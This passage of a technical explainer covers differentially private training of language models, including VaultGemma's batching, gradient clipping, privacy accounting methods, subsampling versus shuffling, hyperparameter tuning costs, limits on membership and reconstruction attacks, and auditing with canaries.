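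VaultGemma's developers avoided this by processing each batch in pieces. They used 2,048 chips, each of which processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per update. This gave them room for 524,288 sequences, slightly more than the expected batch. The batch size typically varies by only about 720 from step to step, so the program can fill the spare places with padding and almost never has to drop a sequence. Each of the 64 rounds adds its own noise, and because the variances of independent noise add, each round needs only an eighth of the total standard deviation.

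The added training time depends heavily on the software. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, a naive program can be orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training, while versions written in JAX, Google's numerical computing library, have taken about 25% to 50% longer. In *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, Balle and McKenna (2025) describe the toolkit used to clip gradients and add noise when training VaultGemma, and warn that DP-SGD is hard to implement both correctly and efficiently.

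A program can save memory by computing only the length of each record's gradient. It finds these lengths in one backward pass through the network, then multiplies each record's loss by min(1, C/‖g‖). A second backward pass on the sum of the rescaled losses gives the sum of the clipped gradients, because scaling a loss scales its gradient by the same factor. Lee and Kifer's version handles one layer at a time, so it needs memory for each record's gradient in that layer. A later method, ghost clipping, finds the length without forming the gradient, by comparing every token in the sequence with every other.

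Ghost clipping uses less memory than Lee and Kifer's method for short sequences, but more for long ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, Lee and Kifer's method stores about 17 million numbers per sequence. Ghost clipping stores about 2 million for a sequence of 1,024 tokens, but 20 billion for one of 100,000 tokens.

*Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory needed for long texts by estimating gradient lengths. The method projects each layer's gradient onto a few random directions, about 32 in the experiments, and estimates the length from the projections. For a sequence of 100,000 tokens, this requires storing about 3 million numbers.

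If an estimate is too low, the program clips too little and can let through a gradient longer than C. The sensitivity is then no longer exactly C, so the usual proof doesn't apply. Ullah and colleagues therefore include the probability of errors of each size in the privacy calculation, which in practical settings requires only slightly more noise. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to classify, summarise and answer questions about long texts, the model did as well as with exact clipping. For the largest layer, the method used up to 40% less memory and half the computation.

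## How is the privacy budget counted over a whole training run?

Each DP-SGD step has its own privacy guarantee, but the guarantee for the released weights has to cover all the steps together. Developers calculate this total with a method called a privacy accountant. A better accountant lets them prove a lower ε for the same run, although the finished model reveals just as much. A developer with a fixed privacy budget can therefore train with less noise.

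### Ten thousand small steps

Suppose a run has 10,000 steps, each with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0. Basic composition adds up the values:

kε = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

An ε of 100 gives no practical protection. Advanced composition accepts a small probability allowance δ′ and gets a far lower total. Dwork and Roth's textbook gives the formula

ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is about 5.3 and the second about 1, so the total ε is about 6.3. If each step also has its own δ, the total δ is kδ + δ′. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) gives a later version in which the second term is kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is about half as large and lowers the total ε to about 5.8.

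The main term grows with the square root of k because the evidence from different steps partly cancels. The privacy loss of a result is the logarithm of its probability with the record divided by its probability without it. A positive loss suggests the record was in the data, and a negative loss suggests it wasn't. With ε = 0.01, the most revealing step works like the biased coin in the coin-tossing survey and gives the true answer 50.25% of the time. If the record is in the data, the loss is +0.01 with that probability and −0.01 otherwise, so it averages only 0.00005. Over 10,000 steps, the losses add up to 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Basic composition allows for all 10,000 losses being positive, which has a probability with nearly 3,000 zeros after the decimal point.

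### Tracking the whole distribution

Advanced composition uses only the ε and δ of each step, so it has to allow for more loss than occurs. With the biased coins, the total loss exceeds the 5.8 limit in about one run in 14 million, although δ′ allows for one in a million. Another problem is that with Gaussian noise, each step has a different ε for every δ. The developer has to pick one pair before adding up the steps, which discards the information in the other pairs.

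Rényi accounting keeps more of this information. Let P be the distribution of results with the record and Q the distribution without it. The Rényi divergence of order a, for any a above 1, is

D_a = ln( E_Q[ (P/Q)^a ] ) / (a − 1)

where E_Q is the average over results drawn from Q. Higher orders give more weight to results that are much more probable with the record. At each order, the developer adds up the divergences of all the steps, then converts the total to an ε for the chosen δ:

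ε = D_a + ln(1/δ) / (a − 1)

The developer repeats this for many orders and keeps the lowest total ε. In the example, each step has a divergence of at most aε²/2 at order a, so the total is at most a/2. An order of about 6.3 gives the lowest total ε, 5.8. A tighter conversion formula lowers this to about 5.2. Abadi and colleagues used an early form of this method, the moments accountant, in 2016.

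Some of the precision is lost in the conversion. An accountant based on privacy loss distributions avoids this by storing the probability of every possible loss and computing the distribution of the sum numerically. If L is the total loss when the record is present, then

δ = E[ max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)) ]

Only runs with a privacy loss above ε contribute to δ, and each contributes only its excess. For the biased coins, this gives an ε of about 4.9 at δ = 10⁻⁶. No accountant can give a lower ε that holds for every mechanism with these step guarantees, because the coins reach this value.

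Trade-off curves contain the same information, since the lowest miss rate at every false-alarm rate determines δ for every ε. They are convenient for Gaussian noise because a single number μ describes each step, and the μ for the whole run is √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …). Each biased coin behaves almost like a Gaussian step with μ = 0.01, so 10,000 of them together have a μ of 1, and ε is again 4.9.

| Method | What it tracks for each step | Total ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
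|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | ε | 100 |
| Advanced composition, textbook version | ε and δ | 6.3 |
| Advanced composition, later version | ε and δ | 5.8 |
| Rényi accounting | Weighted averages of the probability ratio | 5.2 to 5.8 |
| Privacy loss distribution or trade-off curve | The full distribution of losses | 4.9 |

The choice of accounting method can matter more in real training. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) calculated ε for 10,000 steps of DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Rényi accounting gave 3.43, and privacy loss distributions gave 1.96.

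### What random sampling adds

These totals are so low for such weak noise because each batch is a random sample. Suppose a step has guarantee ε when the record is in the batch, and the program includes the record with probability q. If it leaves the record out, the result has the same distribution as it would without the record. If it includes the record, any result becomes at most e^ε times as probable. Averaging the two cases gives a new guarantee of

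ln( 1 + q(e^ε − 1) )

Drawing each batch at random strengthens a training step's privacy guarantee, an effect called amplification by subsampling. If a step has ε = 1 before amplification and each record has a one in 1,000 chance of being drawn, the step's ε falls to 0.0017. This depends on keeping the batches secret, so the amplification disappears if the developer publishes a log of which records were in which batches.

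VaultGemma relies heavily on random batch sampling, because its noise alone would hardly hide a sequence known to be in a batch. Its 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, and the expected batch size is 517,989 sequences. Based on the published figures, a given sequence has an estimated 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch, and would enter about four of the 100,000 batches on average.

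An attacker who sees a noisy sum therefore has to consider that the sequence was probably not drawn, even if it is in the training data. Suppose the sum is 1,000 times more probable with the sequence in the batch than without it. If every sequence in the training data were certain to be in that batch, the attacker's odds that this one was in the training data would rise a thousandfold. With a 1 in 25,000 chance of being drawn, the odds are multiplied by only 1 + 999/25,000, a rise of about 4%.

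*VaultGemma* reports that the whole training run has an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which Google calculated with privacy loss distributions. If an attacker could identify the four batches that might contain a sequence, the exact condition for Gaussian noise would give an ε of about 25 at the same δ.

The estimate also suggests that rare, highly revealing steps determine the total. For a single step to multiply the odds by e², or 7.4, its noisy sum must be about 160,000 times more probable with the sequence in the batch than without it. This requires the program to draw the sequence and then add noise about 6.5 standard deviations in the direction of the sequence's contribution. The probability of this happening during the whole run is roughly one in eight billion, which is close to δ. A normal approximation to the total privacy loss gives such events almost no weight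 and would put ε at about 0.3, so developers need an accountant that computes the extremes accurately.

A δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is about one in nine billion. By the same estimate, it is slightly larger than 1/n, where n is the number of sequences, so it is above the usual recommended level. A δ this large could in principle allow a mechanism to publish a random sequence, but DP-SGD's Gaussian noise doesn't fail in that way.

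### Poisson sampling and shuffling

The proofs behind these figures assume Poisson sampling, in which the program decides independently at every step whether to include each record. Most training code instead shuffles the dataset, splits it into equal-sized batches, and uses every record once per epoch. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they shuffled in practice but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. Shuffling is simpler because datasets are often too large for fast random access and AI chips work best with batches of a fixed size. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) adds that shuffling lets developers add privacy to an existing training program without redesigning it.

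Shuffling can give a much larger ε than Poisson sampling. In the run with a noise multiplier of 0.5, Chua and colleagues proved that shuffling has an ε above 10.99, compared with less than 1.96 for Poisson sampling. Using the records in a fixed, public order gives 10.997, so shuffling provides almost no amplification here. With a noise multiplier of 1.3, ε is above 0.26 for shuffling and below 0.031 for Poisson sampling. A developer who shuffles but reports the Poisson figure may therefore be claiming a stronger guarantee than the model has.

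Shuffling is weaker than Poisson sampling partly because the other records can reveal which batch a record is in. Suppose each batch has 100 records, and every record except one contributes −C in some direction. That one contributes C if it is real and nothing if the developer has blanked it out. Its batch sums to −98C if it is real and −99C if it is blank, while every other batch sums to −100C, so its batch tends to stand out either way and the attacker knows which one to examine. With Poisson sampling, the number of other records in a batch varies independently of whether this record is there, so their sum doesn't reveal which batch it is in.

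Training for several epochs doesn't remove the problem. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proved lower limits on ε for multi-epoch training, both with reshuffling before each epoch and with the first order kept throughout. They also trained models with shuffling and with Poisson sampling, and found similar accuracy when the noise was the same. At small values of ε, however, shuffling needs more noise to reach the same guarantee, and the shuffled models did worse even though the comparison used the most optimistic privacy figures for shuffling.

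Truncated Poisson sampling makes Poisson sampling practical by padding or trimming each sample to a fixed size. The privacy accounting includes the small effect of dropping records. VaultGemma's developers started with uniform batches and later switched to this method to get the best guarantee with the least noise. Padding took up less than 2% of each batch.

Researchers still have no tight way to calculate ε for shuffling, according to *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026). The leading replacement is random allocation, which assigns each record independently to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. Batch sizes then stay close to their average, and the privacy loss is usually close to that of Poisson sampling. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) derives tight formulas for random allocation's trade-off curve. Developers can't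 reuse the Poisson calculation unchanged, because the worst-case pair of distributions for Poisson sampling doesn't cover every part of random allocation's privacy curve, as *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* proves.

### A lower limit on the noise

Better accounting can't make very weak noise private. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, considered one shuffled epoch with M steps. They measured privacy by the separation κ (kappa), the greatest distance between the trade-off curve and the straight line that represents guessing. It is 0 when an attacker can only guess and approaches 0.71 when an attacker can always tell. They proved that at least one of these must hold:

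σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)  or  κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

For M = 100,000, either the noise multiplier σ is at least about 0.21 or the separation is at least about 0.32. With a separation of 0.32, the attacker can choose a test whose false-alarm and miss rates total at most 0.54, compared with 1 for guessing.

The proof uses an attacker who knows the sum of all the other clipped gradients in each batch and subtracts it from the published sum. This leaves only noise at every step, except that if the record is present, one unknown step also contains its gradient, which in the worst case has length C. After dividing by the noise's standard deviation, the attacker has M random numbers, one of which may be shifted by 1/σ, and declares the record present if the largest exceeds 1/σ. The largest of M standard normal draws is typically a little below √(2 ln M), so noise alone rarely causes a false alarm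 when 1/σ is greater than √(2 ln M). Under that condition, with M = 100,000, the test raises a false alarm at most 8% of the time and detects the record at least half the time.

The result also holds for Poisson sampling, with a weaker bound on κ. Poisson sampling has about a 37% chance of never drawing the record in one epoch, which reduces the minimum separation to about 0.20.

The threshold falls very slowly as M grows, so a larger dataset barely lowers it. Noise above the threshold may still not be enough for privacy. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with batches of 128, the threshold is about 0.29. Ertan and van Dijk used the shuffling accountant from *Scalable DP-SGD* to show that training with exactly this much noise has an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and 219 after 25.

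Ertan and van Dijk also trained models at the threshold to measure the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, accuracy after 25 shuffled epochs fell from 82.2% to 43.4%. A text classifier with 136 million weights fell from 91.4% to 82.6%. Accuracy falls less with larger batches, because they dilute the noise. With CIFAR-10 batches of 4,096, it fell from 54.5% to 48.3%, even though the noise multiplier was higher, at 0.45. The unprotected model was also much worse there, since it made far fewer updates in the same number of epochs. They chose the optimiser settings without noise and kept them fixed, so better tuning might have recovered some accuracy.

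Ertan and van Dijk's theorem therefore rules out very small noise multipliers, but not private training with large batches. VaultGemma's multiplier of 0.614 is almost three times its threshold. They attribute the limit to the attacker assumed in the standard proofs, not to DP-SGD itself. That attacker sees every noisy update and knows the contributions of all the other records. The limit might not apply to a weaker attacker.

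### Hiding the intermediate steps

In most releases, an attacker sees only the final weights. Later updates could plausibly obscure what earlier ones reveal, so composition might overstate the privacy loss. Researchers have proved that it does for convex loss functions, where the total privacy loss can stop growing after a while even if training continues.

Neural networks don't have convex losses, and Annamalai showed that no such improvement can hold for every loss function. He constructed a loss whose gradients make the weights store a running total of the evidence about a record from each step, so the final weights reveal as much as the entire sequence of weights. In his experiments, the leakage from the final model alone matched the limit given by ordinary accounting.

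No developer would train with that loss function, so ordinary training may still allow better guarantees. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) tested this by choosing a record's gradients in advance to make the record as easy as possible to detect in the final model. Hiding the intermediate models gave no extra privacy when they inserted a gradient at every step. When they inserted gradients only at some steps, an attacker who could also design the loss still reached the standard limit if batches were large relative to the noise. They found strong evidence of extra privacy with small batches, though less than in the convex case. This isn't encouraging for large models, since private training works best with very large batches.

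Privacy loss can be proved to level off without assuming convexity if the weights stay within a bounded set. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, showed this for training that moves the weights back into such a set after each update. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (2024) also proves a bound that levels off, again assuming a bounded set. Cebere and colleagues consider the restrictions in Asoodeh and Diaz's work unrealistic for large networks. Developers therefore still count every step as if they had published its result. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, conclude from earlier tests that this method overstates the privacy loss less than practitioners had hoped, at least in the worst cases researchers have constructed.

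### Tuning on the same data

Developers usually try several learning rates, batch sizes and clipping bounds, then release the model that performs best. If the trial runs use the private records, the choice of the best run can reveal something about those records, as the choice of C can. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) reports that it is still common to tune a private algorithm exhaustively but count only one run toward the privacy budget.

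Suppose a developer trains a fixed number k of models, each with privacy budget ε, and releases only the best. The released model is bad only if all k are bad. One record can change the probability that a single model is bad by a factor of up to e^ε, so it can change the probability that all k are bad by a factor of up to e^(kε), even if the other models are kept secret.

*Private Selection from Private Candidates* (2018) showed that if a developer chooses the number of tuning runs at random, the total ε grows by a constant factor instead of in proportion to the number of runs. A bad result may then mean only that there were few runs, so it is weaker evidence about whether a particular record was used. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) analysed several ways of choosing the random number and found that tuning can still double or even triple ε. It suggests that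 developers who can't accept this increase publish two values of ε, one for the final training run and one for the whole process.

Later analyses have reduced the privacy loss that must be counted for hyperparameter tuning, but have not eliminated it. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) uses numerical accounting because the leading methods still added significant privacy loss. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* constructs a case in which the true loss is almost as high as the known bound, so no bound that holds for all algorithms can be much lower. Methods that use the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings need a separate analysis.

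Another option is to tune small models and transfer the settings to the large one. This saves computing power, but the search still uses some of the privacy budget. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) adds the privacy loss from the search to that of the final run, either directly or with Rényi accounting. VaultGemma's developers chose its settings from many smaller runs, including seven learning rates for each configuration. Their technical report doesn't give the privacy loss for these runs. If any of them used the same private sequences as the final run, the ε of 2 would cover only the final run, and the total for the whole project would be higher.

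## What does a stated ε stop an attacker from learning, and how is it checked?

A stated ε limits how well any attack on the released weights can work. For membership inference, the attacker's detection rate is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. If ε is 2, δ is negligible and the attacker accepts false alarms 1% of the time, the attack has at most a 7.4% chance of detecting a record that was in the training data.

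At ε = 8 the same calculation gives 2,981%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. The definition also applies with the two datasets swapped, which means an attacker must miss at least 0.99/2,981, or 0.03%, of training records. The guarantee therefore allows an attacker to detect up to 99.97% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Guessing a secret

It is harder to work out what a record contains than whether it was used, because the attacker has to pick the right answer from many possibilities. Suppose a record contains a secret that is equally likely to be any of N values. For each value, compare a model trained on the record with a model trained without it. The attacker is at most e^ε times as likely to name that value with the first model, apart from δ. With the second model the attacker's answer has no connection to the secret, so it is right with probability 1/N. Averaging over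 all the values gives

chance of success ≤ e^ε / N + δ

With a negligible δ, a secret that someone could guess once in a million tries has at most about a 7 in a million chance of being revealed at ε = 2. At ε = 8, the limit is about 0.3%. At ε = 14, e^ε is about 1.2 million, so the limit is above 100% and no longer rules anything out.

If Anna Berg's ten-digit phone number appeared in just one of VaultGemma's training sequences, the model's ε of 2 and δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ would limit an attacker's chance of guessing it in one try to about 8.5 in ten billion. Extra guesses and outside knowledge both raise the chance of guessing the number without the model, and the limit rises with that chance.

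### Tighter limits on reconstruction

The formula above holds for every mechanism with the given ε and δ, including some that leak much more than Gaussian noise does. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, looked for tighter limits. They assumed an attacker who knows every training record except one. Against image classifiers trained without privacy, they trained a second network to take the classifier's weights and output the missing image, and it often produced a close copy. They then proved a limit based on the Rényi divergence D_a, which privacy accountants already compute. If κ is the chance of success without the record, the chance with it is at most

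(κ · e^(D_a))^((a − 1)/a)

for every order a above 1. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) tightened this further in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* by using the whole trade-off curve. For Gaussian noise, whose curve depends on the single number μ, the limit becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ )

With δ = 10⁻⁶, an ε of 8 corresponds to a μ of about 1.5. For the one-in-a-million secret, the attacker's chance of success is at most 0.3% under the general formula, about 0.1% under the Rényi limit, and about 0.06% under the trade-off curve.

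| ε, with δ = 10⁻⁶ | Detection at 1% false alarms, any mechanism | Detection at 1% false alarms, Gaussian noise | One-in-a-million secret, any mechanism | One-in-a-million secret, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.0008% | 0.0008% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 21% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 14 | Over 99.99% | 54% | No useful limit | 1.0% |

The difference is greatest at large ε. The curve for DP-SGD with random sampling is not exactly Gaussian, so Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle estimated its limits numerically. They found that two training runs with the same ε and δ but different settings can differ considerably in how well an attacker can reconstruct a record. A developer who reports only ε and δ therefore leaves out information outsiders need to judge this risk.

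Longer secrets are safer. A passage with 100 unpredictable bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, so even at ε = 14 the first term of the general formula is only about 10⁻²⁴, and δ is the larger term. Cyffers summarises the work of Balle, Cherubin and Hayes as showing that an attacker cannot reconstruct the data as long as ε stays small relative to the number of dimensions. This reassurance doesn't apply to short secrets such as a diagnosis or an HIV test result.

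### The dispute over large ε

Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, deny that an ε between 1 and 10 is safe, although machine learning researchers often treat such values as good. They point out that a coin-tossing survey with ε = 8 would record each respondent's true answer 99.97% of the time. In 2011, Dwork suggested values such as 0.01 or 0.1, and in some cases ln 2 or ln 3 (about 1.1). Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also found that many published models had a δ close to or above 1/n. In their view, training with such parameters amounts to ordinary noise addition, and developers should measure its protection by experiment instead of relying on the definition of differential privacy.

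With a negligible δ, differential privacy limits the attacker's advantage, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). This limit is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.999 at ε = 8. One of their arguments relies on a theorem with a looser limit, e^ε − 1, which exceeds 1 for ε above 0.7 and so places no limit on an attack. Their objection is therefore too strong at ε = 1, although it holds for values as large as 8.

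Cyffers replies that privacy risk is hard to estimate under any definition, and that people blame ε because it makes this difficulty visible. Her example is a survey in which people choose one of 3,790 emoji. The original coin-tossing survey records the true answer 75% of the time with an ε of 1.1. Matching that rate in the emoji survey takes an ε of about 9.3, and with an ε of 1.1 the recorded emoji would be wrong 99.92% of the time. A large ε can therefore leave real uncertainty about a person's true answer when there are many possible answers.

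That uncertainty depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose an observer has learned from another source that someone chose one of two particular emoji. About three times out of four, the survey will record the true one, and the observer can then identify it with odds of more than 11,000 to 1 of being right. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues consider this kind of attacker, while the earlier emoji example concerns one who starts with no information. The definition covers both, but at ε = 9.3 it gives useful protection only against the attacker who starts with no information.

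Cyffers also thinks that anyone who claims privacy without differential privacy should have to justify it. If ε is high even with the best accounting, she would still let the developer use the method, as long as they don't claim a full privacy guarantee.

### How known attacks fare at large ε

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues tested their argument on four image and census classifiers. Their best attack on an unprotected CIFAR-10 model had an advantage of 0.64. DP-SGD reduced this to 0.12 at an ε of about 0.1, and to 0.10 at an ε of about 480. Two standard methods against overfitting also reduced it to 0.10, with much better accuracy. They concluded that these methods protect records about as well as DP-SGD in practice.

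The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the attack was too imprecise to measure small leaks. At an ε of 0.11, no attack can have a true advantage above about 0.06, yet the measured advantages for the four models ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The reported figures are the highest from many attacks and subsets of the data, so chance probably accounts for much of the remaining advantage. The experiment also measured how well attacks detect members in general, whereas differential privacy protects even the easiest record to detect. *LLM-CEG* (Mivule, 2026) reports a similar plateau between ε = 0.5 and ε = 8 for a small language model fine-tuned on made-up clinical records, but that test was small enough that the same doubt applies.

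Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B on Enron emails, using DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of only 1/256. The formal guarantee was a μ of about 9,300, or 443 on the more realistic assumption that an email enters three batches. Neither guarantee offers meaningful protection, since even a μ of 3 allows very accurate attacks. Yet membership inference was much less successful with this tiny amount of noise than with clipping and sampling alone.

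They measured the leakage with canaries, made-up records that an auditor adds to the training data. With the noise, every older type of canary had a measured μ below 1.35, the level at which an attacker detects 75% of records with a 25% false-alarm rate. Some of the canaries that Mitchell and colleagues had designed still had a μ above that level. An auditor who used only the older types would have found no reason for concern. Weak noise can therefore defeat many known attacks, but a developer who relies on it is assuming that nobody will find a better attack.

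### Auditing with canaries

A privacy proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower limit by attacking the training procedure. In the traditional method, the auditor chooses a test record, called a canary, and trains many models, some with it and some without. The auditor uses the attack to guess whether each model had the canary in its training data. A high ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate shows that ε must be large.

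The auditor has to allow for luck. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) gives the usual formula:

ε ≥ ln( (lowest plausible detection rate − δ) / highest plausible false-alarm rate )

Suppose the attack reports the canary in 300 of 1,000 models trained with it and in 10 of 1,000 trained without it. The ratio is 30, which suggests an ε of 3.4. But at 95% confidence the true rates could be as close as 27.2% and 1.8%, so the audit shows only that ε is at least 2.7. Even an attack that made no mistakes on these 2,000 models couldn't show that ε is above about 5.6. *Canaries in the Bank* also applies the formula to the attacker's success at ruling out absent canaries, and keeps the higher of the two lower bounds on ε.

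An audit can disprove a claimed ε but can't confirm it. If the audit's lower limit on ε exceeds the developer's claim, either the proof or the code is almost certainly wrong. If the limit is well below the claim, the true ε may be smaller than the proof guarantees, or the attack may be too weak.

### One training run

Few developers can afford to train a large model twice, let alone 2,000 times. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to audit a model by planting many canaries at once:

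1. Prepare a set of canaries and toss a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train one model on the real data and the included canaries.
3. Score each canary, for example by how much training reduced the model's loss on it.
4. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses and find the largest ε that is too small to explain them.

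The last step relies on the coin tosses being independent. Even after learning every other toss, the auditor starts at even odds for each canary, so with ε = 2 and δ = 0 each guess has at most an 88% chance of being right. Steinke and colleagues proved that the total number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given number than if each guess independently had an 88% chance of being right. Out of 1,000 guesses, the auditor should get at most about 881 right, give or take 10. An auditor who got 930 right could confidently reject the claim that ε is 2. A nonzero δ requires a small correction.

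One test of the method used CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. The auditor had white-box access, so it could see every intermediate version of the model and insert any gradient. Each canary's gradient was zero except in one coordinate, which made it easy to trace. For models with a proven ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit found lower limits of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, planting the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

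Part of the gap between the audited ε and the true ε comes from counting only right and wrong guesses. Steinke and colleagues simulated 100,000 canaries, each hidden by Gaussian noise with a true ε of 4.38. The best audit guessed on 1,510 and got 1,439 right, which gives a lower bound on ε of only 2.675. The strongest evidence comes from very rare noise values, but a count of correct guesses gives them no extra weight.

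*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates a lower limit on ε directly from the canaries' scores. Each score is the sum of small contributions from many training steps, so the scores of included and excluded canaries form two bell curves. The method estimates both curves and calculates the ε needed to produce them. On CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 8, it found a lower limit of about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for the method of Steinke and colleagues and 4.7 for a later one. The result assumes that the bell curves are accurate far into their tails. The method also requires white-box access, which outsiders don't have.

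An auditor with black-box access can only add ordinary records as canaries and examine the final model. Too few canaries provide too little evidence, but a model may be unable to memorise a very large number. Canaries can also interfere with each other. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) explain that if two canaries are similar, including one makes the model respond less to the other. They design image canaries that the model represents in unrelated ways, which improved detection with up to 100 times less computation than earlier designs. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) also reports lower limits on ε several times higher than before, but the gains were less consistent at ε = 1, where the noise hides most of the signal.

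### Audits of language models

Language models are harder to audit because it is unclear what text makes a good canary. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) used tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of tokens that never appear next to each other. These canaries were enough to show an ε of about 1 for a model with a proven ε of 4, without seeing the intermediate models or training any others for comparison.

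Random text isn't always the easiest to memorise, particularly when the developer fine-tunes only a small set of added weights. Mitchell and colleagues therefore use a language model to write plausible emails at a high temperature, a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often, so the text is unusual but still resembles language. They made 6,000 of these emails as canaries, planted half in the fine-tuning data, and scored each by how much fine-tuning raised its probability. With ten copies of each planted canary and no privacy protection, the attack on Gemma 3 12B separated the planted canaries perfectly from the rest. Because this tests protection for a group of ten identical records, it doesn't give an ε for one record. The canaries contain no private data, so auditors can read and repeat them freely.

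Developers must plant such canaries before training. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, showed how to audit finished models using random strings already in the data, such as the cryptographic hashes that programmers post with their code. The auditor generates fresh strings of the same kind and tests whether the model ranks the real one above them. If the model has ε = 2 and δ = 0 for replacing a string, an auditor who mixes each real string with 99 fresh ones can pick the real one at most 6.9% of the time, compared with 1% by guessing.

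Rossi and colleagues found tens of thousands of strings suitable for this test in two large public training collections. The auditor must know some of the training data, and the test applies to the record-level guarantee only if each string occurs in a single record. A model may also memorise a hash more or less easily than a sentence about a person.

### Errors that audits have found

*UniAud* (2025) notes that a flaw in the sampling, clipping or noise of DP-SGD can raise the real risk. Such flaws are hard to notice because the faulty program still trains a model, often a more accurate one.

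In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested a published method for private training that claimed an ε of 0.21 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with unusually good accuracy. They trained many models with and without one altered image and showed, with near certainty, that the method's true ε was at least 2.79. The claimed ε would let one record change the probability of a result by up to about 23%, but the true ε allows at least a sixteenfold change.

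*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* used audits to measure the effect of a more common mistake, which is shuffling the data but reporting the ε for Poisson sampling. In some settings, the measured leakage was up to about four times the bound the developers had calculated.

A loose audit misses errors like these unless they are large. If an audit typically recovers 40% of the true ε, as the method of Steinke and colleagues did at ε = 8, it would not contradict a claimed ε of 8 until the true ε reached about 20. An audit that recovers 84%, like that of Agrawal and colleagues, could contradict the same claim at about 9.5. They report that their method catches violations that earlier audits miss.

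Balle and McKenna included in JAX-Privacy, the toolkit used to train VaultGemma, tools for planting canaries and measuring leakage at each step. These tests check the program only for the run that contains the canaries, so they would not reveal that a developer had tuned the settings on private data in earlier runs.

### What a credible claim must state

In its 2025 *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and the privacy unit at the top. Both depend on the layers below, which include correct algorithms, the choice of whom to trust with the raw data, and ordinary security. For example, a small ε does not protect people whose original records are stolen from the developer's server.

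NIST stresses the privacy unit because the same ε can protect very different things. A guarantee for one event, such as a single purchase or message, may hide that event but reveal a habit that appears in hundreds of events. Cyffers likewise thinks the definitions of neighbouring datasets and of the published output deserve more scrutiny than the exact value of ε. She cites Apple's first use of differential privacy, which allowed each person an ε budget of 16 per day, so the total became meaningless within days.

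For a trained model, a claim that outsiders can assess therefore needs to include:

- ε and δ, preferably with the full trade-off curve or μ, since one pair of numbers can describe runs with different reconstruction risks.
- The privacy unit, and whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding, removing, replacing or blanking out that unit.
- Which data the guarantee covers, including any earlier training on public text that might contain the same private records.
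- What the developer releases, and whether later training or other releases use the same data.
- How the program actually drew its batches, and which accountant calculated the total.
- Whether ε includes the runs used to choose the settings.
- The results of any audit, with the type of canary, the auditor's access and the confidence level.

VaultGemma's technical report gives most of this information, but not the privacy loss from tuning, so others can recalculate ε for the final run. A company that says only that it trained a model "with differential privacy" tells the public almost nothing, because the definition allows any finite ε, even one in the thousands.

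## What can still leak when the guarantee holds?

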